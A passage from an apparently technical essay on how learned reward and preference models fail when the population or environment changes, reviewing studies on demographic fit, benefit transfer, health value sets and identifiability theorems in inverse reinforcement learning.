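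*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven openly available reward models with demographic groups. The study had each model score every possible answer to survey questions and converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It then compared these percentages with the answers people gave, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The questions came from OpinionQA, which covers 493 Pew survey questions and 60 US demographic groups, and from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated language models' responses.

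How well a preference model matched people depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The models agreed more on which groups they matched relatively well, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across models on OpinionQA. The correlation was 0.91 when Elle compared only income groups and 0.05 when the comparison was by citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Elle found no evidence that prompting a model to take a particular group's view removed these biases.

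The consistency suggests that different reward models fail the same people, so a developer could not fix the problem just by switching models. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. A model whose scores hardly vary produces nearly equal percentages for every answer, so it will appear to match an evenly divided group even if it has learned nothing about that group. More importantly for distributional shift, Elle used already trained models and did not control whose judgements they had learned from. The study shows that reward models fit some groups better than others, but not how much of the difference comes from training on one group and testing on another.

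*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) controls whose feedback the models receive. Models tuned on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' feedback, and models tuned on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black raters' feedback. Models tuned on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Each effect was limited to the quality the raters had judged, so women's feedback on toxicity, for example, had no significant effect on emotional awareness. These results establish that whose feedback a model is tuned on affects its behavior, but not that conservatives would be dissatisfied with the model tuned on liberals' feedback, because the study scored all the models on the same measures and didn't ask each group to rate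 the other's model.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. They took two reward models trained on broad preference data and checked how often each agreed with PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. For each country, they then tuned a copy on some participants and tested it on others.

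| Reward model | Agreement before tuning, seven-country average | Agreement after tuning on each country | Mexico, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.55% | 62.12% | 51.64% and 60.93% |
| Tülu 3 | 62.55% | 62.86% | 51.64% and 52.19% |

Both general models were barely better than chance at predicting what Mexican participants preferred. Tuning on local data greatly improved the OpenAssistant model's predictions for Mexico but worsened them for South Africa, where agreement fell from 64.06% to 61.80%. For Tülu 3, local data made almost no difference on average. If training on a foreign population were that model's main problem, local data should have helped more.

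Oh and colleagues also examined the comparisons where the general model had disagreed with a country's participants. After ordinary tuning on that country, the OpenAssistant model got only 27% of these right. Tuning therefore corrected about 11 of every 100 comparisons overall, but agreement rose by less than 4 points, so the tuned model must have got wrong another 7 or 8 that the general model had right. Some of the remaining disagreements probably come from inconsistent ratings, which no model could predict.

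Even this test leaves uncertain how much worse preference models do when the population changes. Oh and colleagues left out participants from the US and the UK, whom they took to represent majority opinion, so the general models have no score on people more like their original raters. They also didn't report how a model tuned on participants from Chile does on participants from Mexico. Tuning also adapts a model to PRISM's controversial topics, whoever did the rating, so some of the gain may come from the change in topics. All the conversations were in English, which may hide differences that would appear in Spanish or Hebrew.

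### Altruism learned from two groups

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to have agents learn altruism, the trait Cannell wants to select for, from people. They recruited 300 US adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player made onion soup in one half of a kitchen, beside another cook, really a computer program, that had to walk further for onions. The player could pass that cook an onion, but this left less time to make soup.

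In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group, scaled so that onions in one's own pot had a value of 1. On that scale, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's function and 0.08 in the White group's.

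The researchers tested the agents in six new kitchen layouts, and the agent trained on Latino participants kept a stronger preference for sharing in every one. They also gave the agents an unrelated task, in which an agent with a regular income could keep its money or donate it to a poorer one. The researchers themselves matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and carried the learned numbers over. The agent trained on Latino participants again gave more.

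The agents moved to new situations, but nobody checked how well an agent trained on one group predicted or pleased the other. Neither group played the donation game, so we cannot tell whether the agents' donations resembled what those people would have given. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this comparison. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, which is a good reason to doubt that a single number for altruism carries over from onions to money.

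The experiment also suggests that such a number can change quickly. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and a random half of them had a computer partner that gave them onions. Back on the easy side in the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as much as in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. One 60-second round of receiving help therefore changed behaviour by at least as much as the difference between the two groups. An agent that learned only from the third round would have inferred different values from the same people than one that learned only from the first.

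The group difference of 0.10 is also less than half the standard deviation within either group (0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants), so an agent with the average altruism of its training group would misjudge many of that group's own members. Culture may not account for the whole difference, since 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants, and Oliveira and colleagues list gender among the other characteristics that influenced how people played.

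### Values and the styles that accompany them

A preference model can also fail in a new population because it learned the wrong thing about the old one. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, these doctors all specialise in family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants clear explanations, or that they want family doctors. Both conclusions fit every choice so far, but they lead to different recommendations when the patient needs a surgeon.

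The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always choose an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the styles are swapped, so that the assistant that avoids harm writes informally and the one that promotes justice writes formally. The model's score is the proportion of its predictions that follow the value instead of the superficial feature, writing style. Across nine models and roughly 105,000 predictions, the score was 0.30, and all nine models scored below 0.5.

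The score was about 0.30 whether a model was shown 5 example choices or 40, as one should expect, because every additional example contained the same coincidence. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.25, and Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. Telling the models to generalise the underlying value raised the score only to 0.33.

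That last result is the most worrying, because it removes the ambiguity about what the researchers wanted. The models could match options to values when told which values were involved, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value from a pattern of choices. Scores also varied somewhat by value. They reached 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and were lowest for keeping faith with others and for self-improvement.

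However, a low score does not always mean the model made a mistake. When a value and a style coincide perfectly, the choices support both explanations equally, and some people do care about style. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their design as a worst case. Adding a few choices that separate value from style might help, as occasionally moving the coin did in CoinRun. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025 and learned only from examples in the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about newer models or about reward models trained on large data sets.

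The benchmark is still relevant to a change of population because coincidences of this kind often hold in one population but not in another. Suppose people in two countries want exactly the same thing from advice, but careful advice is always formal in the first country and formal only half the time in the second. A preference model that favored carefulness in only 30% of the cases where it conflicts with formality, and was otherwise always right, would be right 100% of the time in the first country and 65% of the time in the second.

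### How large the error is when somebody checks

Economists have better data on the size of these errors. Governments often need to know what a cleaner lake or a new park is worth to the people nearby. New surveys are expensive, so analysts apply an estimate from one place to another, a method called benefit transfer. Researchers test the method by estimating the value in both places and comparing the transferred figure with the local one, which most of the studies of reward models don't do.

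Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, collected 1,071 such errors from 31 studies and found a median absolute error of 39%. If the people at a new lake would pay $100 each to clean it, a typical transferred estimate would be off by about $39 in either direction. Differences between people account for only part of this error, because the local estimate has errors of its own and the lakes may differ as much as the people living near them do.

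Analysts can transfer a single value to a new place, or they can transfer a function that relates the value to factors such as income and then enter the new place's figures. Kaul and colleagues found that transferring functions works better, that similarity between the sites matters when analysts transfer a single value, and that combining data from several studies tends to reduce the error. These findings are encouraging for preference models because they suggest that part of the error comes from circumstances a model can take as input.

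*Benefit transfer in Europe* (2004) measured what people in different European countries would pay to avoid episodes of ill health, and found an average error of 38% when it applied one country's values to another. Adjusting for income, health and other demographic differences did not reduce the error. The countries differed consistently in ways that these characteristics did not explain, so a preference model that took them all as input would presumably have done no better. The remaining difference could lie in what people want, how they answer survey questions, or unmeasured circumstances.

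Health economists face the same problem with more standardised data. The EQ-5D questionnaire asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A "value set" turns their answers into a number, where 1 is perfect health, 0 is as bad as death, and negative numbers are worse than death. Countries have their own value sets, which reflect local opinion about how bad each condition is. According to *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’; application for EQ-5D-3L*, researchers tend to borrow a neighbouring country's value set where a country has none.

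Schouten, Frederix and colleagues (2026), in *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses*, tested the effect of borrowing another country's value set by scoring the same patients' answers with different countries' sets. The answers came from two international trials, one of an exercise programme for advanced breast cancer and one of a treatment for kidney failure. In the breast cancer trial, the results for patients outside Germany were as follows:

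| Patients | Score with German values | Score with their own country's values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.856 | 0.791 | −0.065 |
| Spanish | 0.881 | 0.844 | −0.037 |
| Australian | 0.851 | 0.871 | +0.020 |
| Swedish | 0.783 | 0.834 | +0.051 |
| Polish | 0.810 | 0.885 | +0.075 |

Germany borders both the Netherlands and Poland, but using German values overestimates how well off Dutch patients are and underestimates how well off Polish patients are, so borrowing a neighbour's values doesn't even make the direction of the error predictable. By German values, Dutch patients were the second best off of the six nationalities and Polish patients the second worst. By their own countries' values, Polish patients were the best off and Dutch patients the worst.

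These errors are around 8% of the score at most, much smaller than in benefit transfer. The scale probably keeps them small, because everyone agrees on what its 1 and 0 mean, whereas willingness to pay has no upper limit and depends on income. Patients in the trials were also mostly in fairly good health by this measure, and Schouten and colleagues found that value sets differ most for people with a low quality of life. An agent using another group's values would therefore tend to make its largest mistakes about the people who are worst off.

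The largest single difference in the study, −0.110 for British patients in the kidney trial, is mostly due to how British preferences were measured. The UK's official values come from an older version of the questionnaire, with three levels of severity instead of five. Across all the trial's patients, these values gave an average score of 0.673. A new British set published in 2026, based on a newer way of measuring opinion, gave 0.753, close to the German 0.771. A preference model built from the old values would have learned a national difference that was largely a product of the survey.

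Biased values can still lead to good decisions. In both trials, patients who received the new treatment did better than the others under every value set. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.013 to 0.020 years of perfect health per patient in one trial and from 0.045 to 0.058 in the other. The probability that the treatment was worth its price changed by up to 8 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Both groups of patients were scored with the same values, so an error that shifted every score equally didn't affect the comparison. The helper's error doesn't cancel out this way, because it is in the difference between company and quiet.

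A good match on average can also hide errors that affect decisions. *A Comparison of Iran and UK EQ-5D-3L Value Sets* found that the two countries' values gave similar average scores and agreed well overall. But the Iranian values were lower for most severe conditions and higher for mild ones, so a treatment that moves patients from a severe condition to a mild one looks more worthwhile under the Iranian values. The paper warns health authorities that a supplier will probably use whichever value set favours its product.

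## Why behaviour in one environment does not fix the utility function

A preference model can fail in a new environment if the same actions have different consequences there, even when the people want exactly what the training population wanted.

Suppose a helper watches people decide each evening whether to go to a café or stay at home. The café is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and nobody knows which until they arrive. Everyone has the same reward function, R₁, which assigns 1 to a busy café, 0.5 to a quiet one and 0.7 to an evening at home. An alternative reward function, R₂, swaps the two café values, so a busy café is worth 0.5 and a quiet one 1.

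| Chance that the café is busy | Going is worth, by R₁ | Going is worth, by R₂ | Staying at home is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.7 |

At even odds, both functions make going out better by 0.05, so under either one the choice formula gives the same probability of going out, σ(0.05) ≈ 51%. The helper therefore can't learn which function is right, however long it watches. If it settles on R₂ and moves to a town where the café is busy 90% of the time, it will advise people to stay at home. Following that advice lowers their utility by 0.25 an evening, even though they want the same things as the people it learned from.

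The pair of functions comes from Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a single action leads to state 1 or state 2. They use the pair to show that R₁ and R₂ rank an agent's strategies identically in every environment if nothing else carries any reward. The two functions disagree here because people have an alternative worth 0.7. The helper could also tell which function people have by watching what they do after they arrive, since someone with R₂ who finds the café busy would rather go home.

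### What the behaviour leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step, in which an agent in state s takes action a and reaches state s′. The dynamics, T, are the probabilities of each s′ given s and a. The agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying each by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less when γ is low.

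Inferring rewards from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. Skalse and Abate study the three most common assumptions: that the agent always takes a best action, that it follows the choice formula applied to long-run rewards, and that it maximises its rewards plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. They prove that under either the second or the third assumption, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by some combination of two changes.

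One change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same, as in the café:

average of R₁(s, a, s′) over T = average of R₂(s, a, s′) over T

The other, called potential shaping, moves reward between earlier and later steps. It gives every state a credit Φ and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding credit to the utility function when the agent enters a state, and subtracting it when the agent leaves, doesn't change the agent's choices. If the agent always takes a best action, its behaviour is consistent with even more utility functions, because it doesn't show how much worse the other actions were.

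*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) points out that several reward functions often fit equally well, even with infinite data. This does little harm as long as the environment stays the same. Under the two noisy models, every reward function that fits ranks all possible strategies in the same order as the true one.

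### The transfer theorems

That guarantee disappears when the dynamics or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance d between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all strategies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Let f₁ be any of the three standard models in the old environment, and d₂ the distance in the new one. For every behaviour π that the model can produce,

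sup { d₂(R, R′) : f₁(R) = f₁(R′) = π } = 1

where "sup" is the largest value that the distance reaches or approaches. In words, whatever the helper observes, some pair of reward functions explains it perfectly and disagrees as much as possible about the new environment. This holds for any change in T, even in a single state. It also holds for any change in γ, provided that the agent's actions make some difference to what happens next.

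Skalse and Abate illustrate the first case with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. A second function gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Under the second function, trying to go right gives an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so the two functions are equivalent on the slippery grid. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always moves straight, and the second function rewards going left.

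In their example for the discount factor, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop on the way. Adding γX to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting X from the reward for the next step changes nothing for an agent with discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9 and X is 10, the agent gains 9 and then loses 10 one step later, which it counts as a loss of 9. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 counts the loss as 8, so it gets a bonus of 1 for stopping. The bonus grows with X, so even an agent with a discount factor of 0.899 gets a bonus of 10 if X is 10,000. The helper could make this mistake without moving to a new environment, if it planned with a different discount factor from the people it had watched.

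A change in where people start is harmless by comparison. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a function with the right ranking still has that ranking when only the mix of starting states changes, assuming that every state was reachable in training. If a new population differs only in having more evenings that follow a day in a crowd, the problems shown by these theorems do not arise for a helper that has learned what people want after each kind of day.

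### Worst cases and typical errors

The theorems show that a badly wrong function fits the data, but not that a learning algorithm would select it. Skalse and Abate call their approach essentially a worst-case analysis, and add that the learned function may well be close to the true one if true rewards tend to be simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple explanations. On the slippery grid, such an algorithm would select "right is good" over a rule that penalises moves straight right and rewards diagonal ones. The discount example requires implausible preferences, with enormous rewards and penalties that cancel almost exactly.

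The café example is more troubling because R₁ and R₂ are equally simple. Liking quiet cafés is as ordinary as liking busy ones, so a preference for simplicity gives the helper no reason to choose one reward function over the other.

A helper that doesn't know which reward function is right can still hedge. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that a deliberately chosen reward function can do better than an arbitrary one that fits the data, and that the better choice need not fit the data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses a centre point of the functions that fit. The average of R₁ and R₂ values both kinds of café at 0.75, so the helper would recommend going out in the new town. If R₁ and R₂ are equally likely, the expected loss is 0.075 an evening, compared with 0.1 for a helper that picks one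 at random.

### Training a new agent on a learned reward function

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward function trained on an expert's moves in a small gridworld. It closely matched the true reward there but gave significantly different values in other situations, and it would have encouraged an agent to approach an object that destroyed the goal.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward function can fail even when the environment stays the same. They trained a reward model on simulated comparisons between pieces of an agent's behaviour while the agent learned from that model. They then froze the model, used it to train a new agent from scratch, and scored both agents by the true reward.

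In HalfCheetah, a standard test with a simulated running robot, giving the first agent more practice between rounds of comparisons improved its score but lowered the new agent's. McKinney and colleagues suggest that when the first agent is well practised, almost all the comparisons are between good performances, so the reward model learns little about the transition from bad to good, where a new agent needs guidance. They didn't see a significant effect of this kind in their simpler environments.

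One of those simpler environments had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave its states high values by accident. Some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original, because averaging reduced the accidental high values.

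These failures are a kind of distributional shift that can happen with the same people in the same place, because a preference model learns about the situations one agent gets into, and a second agent gets into different ones. Developers would face the same risk if they trained an agent in a simulation and then used its estimates of others' preferences to train a successor.

More recent results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test with reward functions corrected using feedback. New agents performed almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance fell when the new agent trained for much longer than the agents used during the correction. The paper recommends training the new agent for the same number of steps, which is a problem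 for anyone who hopes to reuse a reward function with a more capable agent.

### Watching the same people in different environments

A second café would settle the question that the first one leaves open. Suppose the helper watches the same people in both towns, and let L be the log-odds that they go out, which by the choice formula equals the value of going minus the value of staying at home. If the chances of a busy café are p₁ and p₂, then

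value of busy − value of quiet = (L₁ − L₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

Under R₁, L is 0.05 at 50% and 0.25 at 90%, which gives the right answer, (0.05 − 0.25)/(0.5 − 0.9) = 0.5. Under R₂, the same calculation gives −0.5.

However, the cafés have to differ enough in how often they are busy. After 1,000 evenings in each town, the helper's estimate of L₁ − L₂ has a standard error of about 0.09. Dividing by 0.4 gives an error of 0.22, small enough to make a difference of 0.5 fairly clear. If the second café were busy 51% of the time, the helper would divide by 0.01, and the error would be about 9.

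Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. Earlier work had shown that two experts with the same reward function but different dynamics can reveal it up to an added constant, provided no other change to the reward function would leave both experts' behaviour the same. That result assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' behaviour. The paper gives an example in which the condition holds, but the opposite of the true reward function explains both experts almost perfectly because their actions barely affect what happens in either environment.

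They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle, θ, between the sets of reward changes that the two environments leave open. If both experts' behaviour is within ε of the best possible by the learned function, then an agent that maximises this function in any environment loses at most

ε / (c · sin²(θ/2))

by the true one. Here c depends on the problem, including how randomly the experts act. A small θ has the same effect as two cafés with nearly equal odds.

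Observing a single expert also gives a guarantee, but only for similar dynamics. This is compatible with the theorem that any change in dynamics allows the largest possible error, because the two results measure error differently. Skalse and Abate ask whether the ranking of strategies could be reversed, however little is at stake, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and ask how much the agent could lose. With X capped at 10, a change in the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.899 creates a bonus of at most 0.01. That could reverse a choice between two nearly equal options, but the agent would lose little.

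The guarantees require experts who visit every state and take every action at least occasionally. They become weaker as the experts become more consistent, since a person who never takes the second-best option doesn't reveal how close it came. The constants are also very large. For the most common model of noisy choice, with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case, and their experiment is more encouraging. They learned a reward function from two simulated experts on a grid, one with wind blowing north and the other with wind blowing east. Stronger training winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

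It is harder to ensure that both experts want the same thing when they are people. If the helper watches different people in each town, it can't tell whether their choices differ because of the cafés or because of their tastes. It needs to follow the same people between towns, much as observing one agent in several social groups can help separate its own wants from its concern for others.

### Choosing which environments to observe

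Demonstrations are expensive, so it helps to choose carefully which environments to collect them in. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that developers who already know where the agent will work should take that environment into account while they learn the reward function. Developers who don't know can use the method that Villin, Freihaut and colleagues present in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to choose which environments to watch an expert in.

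The method first takes the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. It then calculates how sensitive the expert's behaviour in each environment would be to the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain, and selects the environment with the greatest sensitivity for the next demonstration. A café with even odds would score zero for the difference between busy and quiet, because that difference doesn't affect behaviour there.

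Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the choice model with a known amount of randomness. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for whatever none of the available environments can reveal, and more demonstrations don't reduce that term. For example, if every café the helper can visit has even odds, choosing carefully among them doesn't help.

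In one experiment, researchers gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 randomly generated environments, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. The environments all differed from one another to a similar degree in some sets and unevenly in others.

| Method | Worst loss (×100), even differences | Worst loss (×100), uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
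| Active choice after taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learning a reward function in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differed evenly, variety mattered more than clever selection, since using each environment in turn removed most of the loss. Selection helped much more when they differed unevenly. The last two rows show that with only one training environment, the inferred reward function did worse than plain copying, so an inferred utility function does not always carry over better than copied behaviour.

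Active choice helped most in a set of 100 mazes, where it did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that nothing else in the maze attracts or repels it. The version that skipped the initial round of turns did best in both experiments, although the proof requires that round.

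All of these experts were computer programs that followed the assumed choice rule exactly and had the same goals in every environment. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who depart from the rule, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under that rule.

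## When choices do not show what people want for themselves

The helper could compare two cafés because it had an accurate model of how people's wants turned into choices. Real people also accept invitations because they find it hard to refuse, and give up things they would enjoy so that someone else can have them. A preference model that treats these habits as wants will fail in a population whose habits differ.

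Suppose people in the training population accept 80% of the invitations they receive. Let the log-odds of accepting be u + b, where u is how much more they want company than quiet and b is the pressure they feel to be polite. An acceptance rate of 80% means that u + b = 1.39. They may want company and feel no pressure (u = 1.39, b = 0), or they may prefer quiet but feel pressure to be polite (u = −0.61, b = 2). Both explanations fit the record equally well, and more data from the same population would not distinguish them. But in a population with the same wants and no pressure to be polite, the first explanation predicts an acceptance rate of 80% and the second predicts 35%.

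### Any behaviour fits any set of wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and any pair with p(R) = π explains it.

For every reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever an agent then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

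Watching people in more environments can resolve the ambiguity that changed dynamics expose, but it can't distinguish someone who always takes the best action according to a reward function R from someone who always takes the worst action according to −R, because the two behave identically in every environment.

An observer who chooses the simplest explanation to avoid such perverse ones may still end up with a useless one. Armstrong and Mindermann find this when they measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In one of the simplest explanations, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Each takes little more than a description of the behaviour, and no correct explanation can be much shorter, because it has to generate that behaviour.

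They also argue that a sensible account of a person would be much longer than these, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and its truth depends partly on the programming language. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible account were the shortest, its reversal would be about as short, since a program that minimises −R is no longer than one that maximises R. An agent that chose the reversed account would give the person the opposite of what they want.

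### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation, and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a machine make the same judgments.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a few modest assumptions achieve. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In the case of the polite guests, if the helper knew that people were indifferent to a certain event, and 88% of them still accepted, it could work out that b = 2 and that they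 would have preferred quiet on the other evenings.

In the experiments, a neural network learned to plan the way a simulated demonstrator did, and the researchers then worked backwards through the network to infer rewards from behaviour. There were twelve demonstrators. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or a tendency to give in to nearby temptations, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred rewards, averaged over each set of six demonstrators.

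| How the observer modelled the demonstrator | Consistent demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed it always takes a best action | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed it follows the choice formula | 75% | 85% |
| Learned its planner, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned its planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 87% | 86% |
| Learned its planner from no particular starting point | 3% | 3% |

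Learning the planner did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, or better, and the observer did not need to know which one was right. The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without the near-optimal starting point, the method recovered almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. In new mazes, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 64% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. A preference model's success at predicting choices is therefore poor evidence that it has correctly identified what people want.

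Learning the biases reduced performance because the network could only plan approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the networks about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Better networks should reduce the loss. The assumption that a person has the same biases in every task is harder to defend, and Shah and colleagues call it very strong. Using a planner learned from one population to interpret another requires the even stronger assumption that both populations have the same biases.

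### How much a wrong model of choice matters

Applying the choice formula to people with a consistent bias can leave an observer worse off than if it had learned nothing. Suppose a helper starts out thinking that a guest is equally likely to prefer company or quiet, by 0.61 in either case. The guest prefers quiet, but accepts eight invitations out of ten to be polite. If the helper doesn't account for politeness, it multiplies the odds that the guest prefers company by 1.85 for each acceptance and divides them by 1.85 for each refusal. After ten invitations, it is 98% sure that the guest prefers company.

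Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found errors this serious in simulations of several common biases. They also found that a bias can help an observer who models it correctly. In one example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake. Only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals the preference. In small random environments, every bias they tried except one made rewards easier to infer, at some strength, than perfectly rational behaviour did. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for moving a model between populations, because it is much easier to know that guests in the new town are polite than to measure how polite they are.

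Theorists disagree about how much damage a small mistake in the model can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error can have enormous effects on the inferred reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely to occur naturally. They also prove a more reassuring result:

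expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of choice

The model's error is the average difference between the assumed and actual choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence. c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The result requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to choose vanilla.

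Their test with real people had ten players try to land a spacecraft on a pad in the game Lunar Lander. The players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. An observer that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones, the error shrank steadily. However, the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. Inferring what a person wants usually involves many more unknowns, and several combinations of them may fit the data equally well.

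Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a unique reward function fits best and for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders. For example, people who prefer company by 0.01 choose it 50.25% of the time, while people who prefer quiet by 0.01 choose company 49.75%. A very small error in the observed behaviour could therefore reverse the inferred preference.

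Skalse and Abate use a measure based on rankings to prove that the standard models can't guarantee a good answer if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount. The inferred reward function can be at least half as far from the true one as the exact opposite of the true one would be. Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so some error in the assumed discount factor is almost certain.

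A wrong value of τ does not cause this harm, because it does not change the order of one person's utilities, but it still distorts sums of utilities across people.

I think the practical risk lies between these results. Skalse and Abate's measure again does not account for the fact that the stakes may be small. But Hong and colleagues' reassuring result applies only if the model of choice is nearly right for the people concerned, and checking the model on the training population does not show a developer that it is nearly right for the deployment population.

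An observer can also be wrong about which options people had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't properly evaluate a cheaper product and buys one in flashy packaging. A robot then infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the shopper's choice is the one they would like least among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

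### How people answer questions about preferences

Developers often ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour instead of watching what those people do. Under the usual model of their answers, people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. But people may also care whether the behaviour was sensible.

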